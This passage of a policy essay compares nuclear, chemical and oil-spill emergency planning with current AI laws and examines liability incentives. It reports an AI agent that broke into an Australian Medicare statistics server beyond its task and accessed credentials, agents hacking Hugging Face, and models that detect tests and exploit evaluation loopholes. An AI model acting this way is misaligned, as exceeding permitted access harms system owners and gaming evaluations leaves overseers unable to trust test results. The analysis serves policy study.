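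The county therefore had no legal veto. In *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987), another federal appeals court confirmed that the county could refuse to help, but noted that only the federal licensing authorities could deny the licence. But the NRC admitted that refusing to help could still block a reactor indirectly if the company's plan was inadequate without government help.

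New York State eventually stopped Shoreham. The state regulates electricity prices, and in September 1987 it refused a price increase for LILCO, which the project had brought close to bankruptcy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* (1988), Governor Mario Cuomo redoubled his efforts to close the plant after the NRC changed its rule. In May 1988 the state and LILCO agreed in principle that LILCO would sell the plant to the state for $1. In return, LILCO could raise its prices by 5% a year for at least three years and perhaps for seven more.

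LILCO kept pursuing its licence while the deal went through. In April 1989 the NRC granted it by four votes to none, making Shoreham the first American reactor licensed on the basis of a company's own plan for the surrounding area, as the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported. LILCO had already promised not to use the licence. The reactor had run only for low-power tests between 1985 and 1987, which used as much fuel as about two days at full power. In 1992 the NRC approved plans to dismantle it.

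### What a refusal can do

The county's refusal gave it power mainly by causing delay. If a $5 billion plant costs its owner 10% a year in interest, each year of hearings adds about $500 million to the bill, even if the owner wins every hearing. The owner therefore has a strong reason to settle.

Delay alone did not stop the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire. Massachusetts refused to plan for its towns just across the border, but the NRC accepted a company plan for those towns under the 1987 rule. Seabrook received its licence in 1990 and went into commercial operation, although its main owner had gone bankrupt. New Hampshire had supported the project and took part in the planning, whereas the opponents at Shoreham included the state that set the company's prices.

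In November 1988 President Reagan ordered FEMA to help companies plan where state or local governments would not, despite his assurance four years earlier. FEMA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover governments that "decline or fail" to plan, including those that take part but leave serious weaknesses in their plans and show no sign of being able to fix them.

No accident at Shoreham tested the evacuation estimates, so the case does not show who was right. Lochbaum (2012), who wrote on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports in *Fission Stories #74* that LILCO eventually persuaded FEMA that people could leave in time. Lochbaum nevertheless thinks FEMA should work through problems with local governments rather than dismiss their doubts about a plan.

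The dispute cost much more than it needed to because it came so late. If the county had studied the roads before LILCO poured concrete, the company could have chosen another site for a small fraction of the cost. Newer American rules allow emergency plans to be settled before construction. If a company applies for a single licence to build and operate a reactor, the NRC must be satisfied with the emergency plans before granting it. The NRC can also approve the plans for a site even earlier. Outside parties can still refuse, but a refusal at that stage does less damage.

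### Two plans, one set of assumptions

Two plans also offer little protection if both rest on the same mistake. A 1990 American law, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska, requires oil companies to write spill plans for federal approval and committees of federal, state and local officials to write plans for each stretch of coast. Both kinds of plan existed on 20 April 2010, when gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The government estimated that nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days.

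President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), describes BP's plan, which nobody seems to have read carefully. BP named a wildlife expert who had died several years before, and listed walruses among the animals at risk, though none live in the Gulf. It also claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Government scientists later estimated that skimming boats recovered about 3% of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels, over the entire spill. The comparison is a little unfair because much of the oil never formed a slick the boats could reach, but BP had not warned of that in the plan.

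The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, approved the plan without sending it to the other agencies that would have to respond. The Coast Guard, which was to lead the response at sea, therefore depended on promises it had not examined. The law had required two plans, but no government agency had checked the company's figures.

The government could direct BP, but it had no equipment of its own for closing a well a mile under water and few officials who understood how to do it. It also relied on poor estimates of the leak, at first 1,000 barrels a day and then 5,000 for most of the first month. The final estimate was about 60,000. The commission concluded that the low figures seem to have hampered efforts to stop the leak, because engineers were choosing methods for a much weaker flow. Several of BP's methods failed before a new cap stopped the oil on 15 July.

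The public side also had problems. Governors and other senior state politicians took over decisions from officials who had trained with the coastal plans, and many of these politicians did not know the plans. Louisiana insisted on building long sand barriers offshore, at a cost of more than $200 million. The commission judged that they trapped very little oil for that money.

The other laws also make outside parties depend on the operator. A European authority prepares for the accidents described in the operator's safety report, and American counties rely on the reactor operator to tell them how bad an accident is. This saves time because the operator usually knows first, but it is dangerous if the outside party has no other source of information. The nuclear rules reduce the danger by requiring equipment that monitors radiation outside the plant, so officials don't have to rely only on an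 operator who may be too optimistic. After 2010, the oil industry mostly responded with better equipment. Drillers now have to show that they could contain a deep-water blowout, and a group of oil companies keeps equipment ready for one.

### What AI laws require

AI laws so far resemble the operator's half of these arrangements. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a very high threshold of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft, and identify and respond to serious safety incidents. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

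They must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must set up a way to receive the reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year. SB 53 does not require it to write a plan for acting on a report. A separate California law from 2024 tells the office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. That analysis would be a good start for a plan, but it does not assign tasks to hospitals or police.

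New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety measures. They must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. Signatories write a safety and security framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. They must file a first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for several other serious harms.

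None of the three requires a public body to write a response plan. The White House Accord adds outside auditors but does not require an outside plan either.

| Regime | Who plans inside | Who plans outside | Who tests | If a plan is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III (EU chemicals) | Operator | Public authority | Each tests its own plan, at least every three years | Operator can lose the right to operate; a country can face court action |
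| US nuclear rules | Operator | State and local governments, or the operator if they refuse | Joint exercises, which the NRC and FEMA assess | No operating licence unless the NRC finds other measures adequate |
| US chemicals law of 1986 | Company contributes to the local plan | Local committee | Committee sets its own exercises | No penalty for the committee; plant keeps running |
| US offshore oil | Company | Committees of officials for each coastal area | Company drills; agencies can call their own | Company needs an approved plan; a weak coastal plan does not stop drilling |
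| California SB 53 | Developer | Nobody | Developer, with outside testers if it chooses | Fine of up to $1 million per violation for the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Nobody | Developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | Nobody | Developer, usually with independent testers | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

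The reporting deadlines also suggest that lawmakers had different purposes. A reactor operator has 15 minutes to report because people may need to move before a radioactive cloud arrives. A report 15 days after an AI incident can help a regulator learn from it, but usually comes too late to help a victim respond. Part of the difference is reasonable, since a developer may need days to work out what its model did, but it does not need days to report a suspicion.

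The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics website shows another gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers, so an intrusion that hurt nobody would probably fall outside it. Even if it qualified, SB 53 would require a report to an office in California, not to the Australian agency whose files the model had opened.

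A law requiring two linked AI plans would first have to name the outside planner. Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans would name one for each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, whom to consult, and what legal power they had to make the computers' owner switch it off. The Seveso annex covers much the same matters for a factory. An AI emergency may be harder to classify, however. Mengesha points out that AI failures often lack the fairly clear boundaries of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.

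Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a missing public plan should delay a model's release. No town has the leverage over an AI developer that Suffolk County had over LILCO, because a model doesn't need local police or roads. If release depended on a national agency's plan, the agency could delay a model by doing nothing, and developers would soon ask for their own version of the realism doctrine. If release didn't depend on the plan, the agency could fall years behind in writing it, as some European chemical authorities did.

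A more modest option is to connect AI developers to plans that governments already have to write. An EU cybersecurity law requires every member state to adopt a national response plan for large-scale cyber incidents. Governments could add a named contact at each major AI developer to those plans, agree with the developers on what a first warning should contain, and rehearse it with them. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without waiting for a new AI law, but it would not cover job losses or a faked election recording.

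## Whether builders foresee side effects better than outsiders

Laws that require two linked plans usually rely on the operator to notice a danger first and warn everyone else. The operator sees the design first and holds the test results. But people tend to look for trouble where they expect it, and a company has little reason to search hard for a fault that could end its product. Outsiders start later and know less about how the technology works, but they may know much more about the people and places it will affect.

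### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described a problem that builders and outsiders both face. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of this to the people and institutions that have adjusted to the technology and want to keep it. For example, a city can easily cancel a planned motorway, but closing it is much harder once thousands of people commute on it and companies have built warehouses at its exits.

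Collingridge wanted planners to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and to keep alternatives available, rather than try harder to predict. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system of many small units, which leaves more options open than a few very large ones. If one of fifty small power stations turns out to be dangerous, its owner can close it.

Despite the dilemma, people have sometimes foreseen a technology's harms early, so it can matter who makes the attempt. Outsiders predicted the harm from leaded petrol almost fifty years before the US government limited it on health grounds, and biologists worried about one kind of genetic engineering before anyone had carried out the experiment that alarmed them.

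### Leaded petrol

In 1921 General Motors found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923 as "Ethyl", with no mention of lead on the label, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998). At the three plants that made the additive, 13 to 15 workers died and more than 300 became psychotic.

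Scientists outside the industry had already worried about the danger to the public. The chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Collingridge described the same dilemma in 1980: a technology's harms may become clear only after it is too widely used to change easily.

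The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, called a conference. The industry's main expert there was Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate its plant. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was actually dangerous, but said they should not abandon such a useful product because of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that the critics had little evidence. Most of the data came from the companies or from government studies that the companies had sponsored. One hospital doctor suggested instead keeping the petrol off the market until somebody proved it safe, but he persuaded few people.

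A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause less obvious chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to let the industry conduct and pay for further studies.

So people outside the industry had foreseen the harm quite well by 1926. They lacked measurements, and for the next forty years nearly all the measurements came from Kehoe. The industry built his laboratory, paid his salary and financed most of his research. It could also require scientists to get approval before publishing, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009).

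Kehoe's central claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He had found it in workers who did not handle the additive but worked in the same plant as those who did. When critics objected, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. He had no unexposed group for comparison and did not seem to realise that he needed one.

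Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered widespread lead contamination by accident while measuring tiny amounts of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and his own chemicals kept spoiling his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified everything that entered it. This let him measure the lead in uncontaminated samples. He compared modern people with mummies from before the Iron Age, and studied tuna from the deep Pacific and dated layers of Greenland ice. In a 1965 paper, he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech's account of his work.

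Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it, so that readers could see how wrong Patterson was. Patterson later said that men from the Ethyl Corporation had offered him money for research that would suit them. After he turned them down, he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute.

These accounts come from Kehoe's opponents. Needleman studied lead's effects on children and spent years in conflict with the industry, and Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first US health rule on leaded petrol. The accounts may be unfair about Kehoe's motives, but his contaminated comparison groups would be a serious error whoever described them.

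The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule to reduce lead in petrol in December 1973. By then cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. The industry predicted that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one, which was small and old, closed and blamed the rule. The share of American children aged one to five with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. Governments have since removed lead from petrol for cars in every country, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

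The episode weakens the idea that early ignorance is unavoidable. In May 1925 sales had stopped and almost nobody depended on the product, so control would have been easy. The government had a committee's advice on what to study next, but it let the companies with the most to lose decide whether to do the studies. The builders did foresee some harm, however. Once workers had died, they took the danger inside their own factories seriously and adopted the committee's recommended precautions.

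### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. One of his students described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher there, phoned Berg to object. Pollack worried that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing virus among people. Berg argued at first, then consulted colleagues and put off the experiment.

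By 1973 other researchers had made it easy to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

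They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk, from little more than ordinary care for low-risk work to sealed cabinets and filtered air for riskier work. They also asked for bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little damage. They thought some experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them from 1978 as evidence built up that the risks were lower than people had feared. By the early 1980s most of the experiments needed no special approval.

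The biologists' forecast was too pessimistic, since nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the experiments they worried about. But their rules were easy to loosen, a quality Collingridge favored in technology policy, so the mistake slowed research for a few years.

Conditions at Asilomar encouraged candour. Most of the participants worked at universities, and the first people to fall ill would have been their own students and technicians. No company yet sold anything made with recombinant DNA, and Genentech, the first to commercialise the method, did not open until 1976. Even so, the warning came from Pollack, a scientist outside Berg's team who knew enough biology to see the danger and had no stake in the experiment.

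The biologists also looked at only part of the problem, as the organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to make disease germs resistant to antibiotics. Residents of towns with laboratories had concerns of their own, which the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up in 1976.

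### What AI developers see first

AI developers can have a model for months before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that ability for many months. The gap varies, and outsiders can't measure it well because companies don't routinely announce what they have finished training.

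Developers also have records of what their models do, which are especially useful for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model breaks into a system it shouldn't once in every 100,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A developer whose model carries out a million tasks a day could find about ten cases in a day's records, if somebody searched them.

Outside evaluators rarely get enough time to compensate for this. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio had to test less than it wanted to. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research,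 another non-profit, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

No law requires companies to let independent evaluators in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it acknowledges that access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. Neither arrangement is as bad as Kehoe's, but in both the evaluator has something to lose by upsetting the company it examines.

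Longer access would not solve everything, because tests predict real behaviour poorly whoever runs them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to one that uses tools, and then to several agents working together, because each addition creates new ways for behaviour to differ outside the test. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only then will give its own developer misleading results too. Bengio and colleagues report that models detecting tests and exploiting loopholes in evaluations have both become more common, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

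Tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue long-term goals. But an agent that cheats only to finish its current task can still damage somebody else's computers.

### Whether technical experts know the risks

People with technical knowledge of AI disagree widely about its dangers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1%. One explanation is that the sceptics don't know the safety research.

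In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in AI. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. He asked how well they knew terms from machine learning and AI safety, then how much they agreed with nine statements about risk.

Many respondents did not know the safety terms. Some 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to pursue certain others, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the literature worried more. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

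The relationship is weaker than these figures suggest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation also does not show that ignorance causes scepticism, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study, and they may account for much of the pattern. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

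Field also tested more directly whether ignorance causes scepticism. He gave each respondent one of four passages to read, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, then repeated the questions. Opinions barely changed. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the survey would have missed a modest effect. But if ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a good short explanation should have made more difference. LeCun, for example, still rejects these arguments after debating them in public for years.

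The worried respondents had gaps too, since they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though many had not studied them. These results are limited evidence about builders specifically, because most respondents did not work for AI companies.

Forecasting tournaments offer a more direct test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists in several kinds of danger with "superforecasters", generalists who had done unusually well at predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

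Nobody can score those estimates yet, but the institute later checked some of the short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Knowing the field helped, but the specialists had still thought a gold medal unlikely. They included academics and safety researchers, so their result does not show how well the companies' own staff would have done.

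### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics site in June shows what happens when a harm starts with a model that outsiders have never seen. The model, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was looking for the government's spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. It failed to get the figures from one health agency, then found that it could send commands to the server behind the Medicare statistics site through a public page, without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

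| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaches the site; neither OpenAI nor the government notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
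| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

For up to 54 days after the breach, neither side knew about it. OpenAI had the evidence all along, but it didn't search for this kind of behaviour until its agents' embarrassing hack of Hugging Face prompted it to review billions of training and evaluation runs. It found the breach during that review.

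For at least 29 days after that, OpenAI knew about the breach without Australia knowing. In early September, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman in California to talk about working together on advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach about three weeks earlier, but there is no sign that Altman knew of it when they met.

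OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* (2026), that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but four weeks of checking did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords. Eighteen days later the company acknowledged that the model had accessed credentials, as A News reports in *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). By then OpenAI had also identified activity at three other public bodies, including the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales.

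At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also supported mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A vague warning in August would have done the agency little harm. The agency could have searched its own records and might have found the stolen credentials before OpenAI did.

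Outsiders therefore did not learn in time. The delay probably did little damage because the site held aggregate statistics and no patient records. If the model had reached individual records or left itself a way back in, the agency would have gone nearly three months without knowing it needed to act.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that testers should examine how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. This model could have received full marks on a test that checked only for the right spending figure.

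### Who foresees what

Builders are better placed to foresee harms that come from the design, especially sudden ones. OpenAI recognised Astra's cyber abilities before anyone else could have tested them, and Berg's colleagues understood what gut bacteria carrying a tumour virus might do. Builders can also find rare misbehaviour in their records, as OpenAI did once it searched them.

Outsiders tend to do better with slow harms that spread thinly over many people, because the evidence appears in blood samples, crime figures or employment statistics, where builders have no advantage. But a company that employs the right scientists can also foresee slow harms, as Exxon's accurate forecasts of global warming show. Outsiders may also be better at foreseeing deliberate misuse in fields they know well. A bank, for example, sees how fraudsters change their methods.

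Outsiders can do little with a correct suspicion unless they can also measure. Henderson was right in 1925, but nobody could prove it until Patterson did so in his clean laboratory forty years later. An Australian agency can also take its own measurements, by monitoring its servers without waiting for a company to notify it. But it cannot find out on its own what an unreleased model can do, so when a harm begins in a developer's tests, the damage may be the first independent evidence outsiders get.

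## Whether builders act on the risks they know about

A builder that foresees a harm still has to decide whether preventing it is worth the cost. The specialists Saeri and colleagues surveyed mostly held AI developers responsible for reducing the risks. But a company also weighs what the harm would cost it, which may be a small part of the total, so it can forecast a disaster accurately and do very little about it.

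### Exxon's forecasts

In the late 1970s the oil company Exxon began researching carbon dioxide and fitted out a tanker to measure the gas in the air and the sea. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the temperature forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. The average forecast was about 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to the actual rate. The scientists also rightly rejected the idea that an ice age was coming.

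But in public, Exxon's managers cast doubt on global warming. In October 1997, two months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits to emissions, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. Supran and Oreskes found in 2017 that about four-fifths of the company's internal documents on the subject acknowledged that people were warming the climate, while about four-fifths of its paid columns in the *New York Times* expressed doubt.

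The company rejects the accusation and points out that its scientists published much of their work. Governments could also read the same science elsewhere, so Exxon did not keep the danger secret. One oil company could not have done much by selling less, since its customers would have gone to a rival. But competition did not force Exxon to run advertisements that contradicted its own scientists.

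Exxon faced little legal risk at the time. In 2008 Kivalina, an Alaskan village that was losing its land to the sea, sued Exxon and other energy companies for the cost of moving. Federal courts dismissed the case.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied when the threat of paying damages makes companies careful enough and when a government should set safety rules. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) he named four things that decide it:

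1. Knowledge: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk.
2. Ability to pay: whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do.
3. Chance of being sued: whether the victims would take it to court.
4. Administrative cost: what the courts or the inspectors cost to run.

Lawsuits work well when companies know more about their risks than the government does, can pay for the harm they cause, and expect their victims to sue. Each company then chooses the precautions that suit its own circumstances. A government that doesn't know each company's risks has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Rules work better when companies could do more damage than they could ever pay for, or when victims can't tell who harmed them. Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, with courts handling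 ordinary accidents and regulators handling serious hazards to health and the environment.

A year earlier, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put the company's incentive into a formula. A company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and *q* is the chance that victims sue. The last term is the harm, *h*, or the company's assets, *y*, whichever is smaller. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company chooses that level only if victims always sue and it can pay in full. Otherwise it spends too little, because it treats the harm as smaller than it is.

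AI developers see their models first, so they are mostly better informed than outsiders to choose precautions. But rare disasters have no track record, so a developer's estimate of the risk may be badly wrong. Shavell also models a case in which the government knows something about the danger that companies don't, as an intelligence agency might if it were watching a terrorist group. Companies that underestimate the danger then take even less care.

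Ability to pay is a bigger problem. The severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. BP, one of the world's largest companies, paid more than $60 billion for the Deepwater Horizon spill. Few companies could pay several times that, and a team of ten that publishes a model's parameters could pay almost nothing.

Many victims would never sue. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written email usually can't find out which model wrote it, and a translator who loses work to AI has no legal claim. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising the damages. If only one victim in five sues, each one who does should receive five times their harm. Raising damages doesn't help with a catastrophe when the company can't pay for even the actual harm.

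Administrative costs favor regulation for some companies and lawsuits for others. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers and courts cost at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives, but these costs arise only after someone is harmed, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. Only about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, so a government could afford to supervise them closely, but it could not inspect every law firm and hairdresser that uses a chatbot.

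On Shavell's reasoning, then, courts can deal with most everyday harms from AI, such as bad tax advice, while catastrophes call for rules.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 billion of damage. Its developer can spend $100 million on a precaution that cuts the chance to 4%. Outside parties can spend $50 million on a plan, such as backup systems for hospitals, that halves the damage if the disaster happens. These figures are invented to show how the two plans interact.

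| Who plans | Cost of planning | Expected damage | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% × $10 billion = $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Builder only | $100 million | 4% × $10 billion = $400 million | $500 million |
| Outside parties only | $50 million | 10% × $5 billion = $500 million | $550 million |
| Both | $150 million | 4% × $5 billion = $200 million | $350 million |

Society does best when both the developer and outsiders prepare. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would willingly take the precaution, because doing so would save it $600 million in expected damages, or $300 million if outsiders had also prepared. But fairly ordinary conditions can lead a developer to skip the precaution.

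A limit on what a developer pays for an accident can lead it to skip a precaution. Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. The developer would pay at most $1 billion, either because the law caps its liability or because it owns no more than that. The precaution would lower its expected bill from $100 million to $40 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it. The precaution would save the developer money only if the limit rose above about $1.7 billion. American law limits what the nuclear industry has to pay for an accident, currently to about $16 billion, but the government also licenses and inspects every reactor, which makes up for some of the missing incentive.

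A developer can also skip the precaution because it underestimates the danger. Suppose it would have to pay for all the damage, but believes that the chance of disaster is 1% and that the precaution would cut it to 0.4%. It again expects to save $60 million, so it doesn't spend the $100 million. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the low estimate, and it learns slowly from experience, since a 10% risk passes without a disaster nine times out of ten. Raising damages would do little to help, because the developer doesn't expect to pay them. A better estimate from an outside reviewer would help if the developer accepted it or the law made the developer act on it.

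Moral hazard arises when the developer pays for only part of the harm. Suppose courts would make it pay 30%, and a $100 million precaution would reduce the expected harm by $600 million. The precaution saves the developer $180 million in expected liability, so it takes care, and the expected total cost is $500 million. If hospitals and towns then prepare in a way that halves the damage, the precaution saves the developer only $90 million, so it stops taking care. The expected total cost rises to $550 million, even though the outsiders' plan was a good one. A law requiring both plans would reduce the total to $350 million.

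This is a real objection to outside plans, but on these figures it applies only if the developer pays between a sixth and a third of the damage. In that range, the plan leads the developer to skip the precaution, which costs society $50 million. A developer that pays less than a sixth never takes the precaution, so the plan can't discourage it and cuts the total cost from $1,000 million to $550 million. A developer that pays more than a third takes the precaution even with a plan in place, and the plan cuts the total cost from $500 million to $350 million. Outsiders who don't know the developer's share do better to prepare unless they are more than 75% sure that it falls between a sixth and a third.

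Different numbers would change the range, and real companies don't calculate so precisely. But moral hazard is a better reason to link the two plans than to do without the outside one.

In Shavell's model, a government can set a lower safety standard when victims can also sue, because the fear of damages pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If companies could pay for only a small part of the harm, or victims would seldom sue, the standard has to be as high as it would be without lawsuits. That would probably be the case for an AI catastrophe.

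Insurance creates a moral hazard of its own, because an insured company has less reason to be careful. Shavell points out that an insurer that can see how careful a company is will charge careless companies more, which preserves their incentive. If the insurer can't see this, it should leave part of the loss with the company. Insurers don't yet seem confident that they can price AI risks. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought permission from state regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

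### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Some developers accept that the risks are serious and promise to act on them whether or not anyone could sue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went furthest. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely out of concern for safety, and in September 2023 it published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

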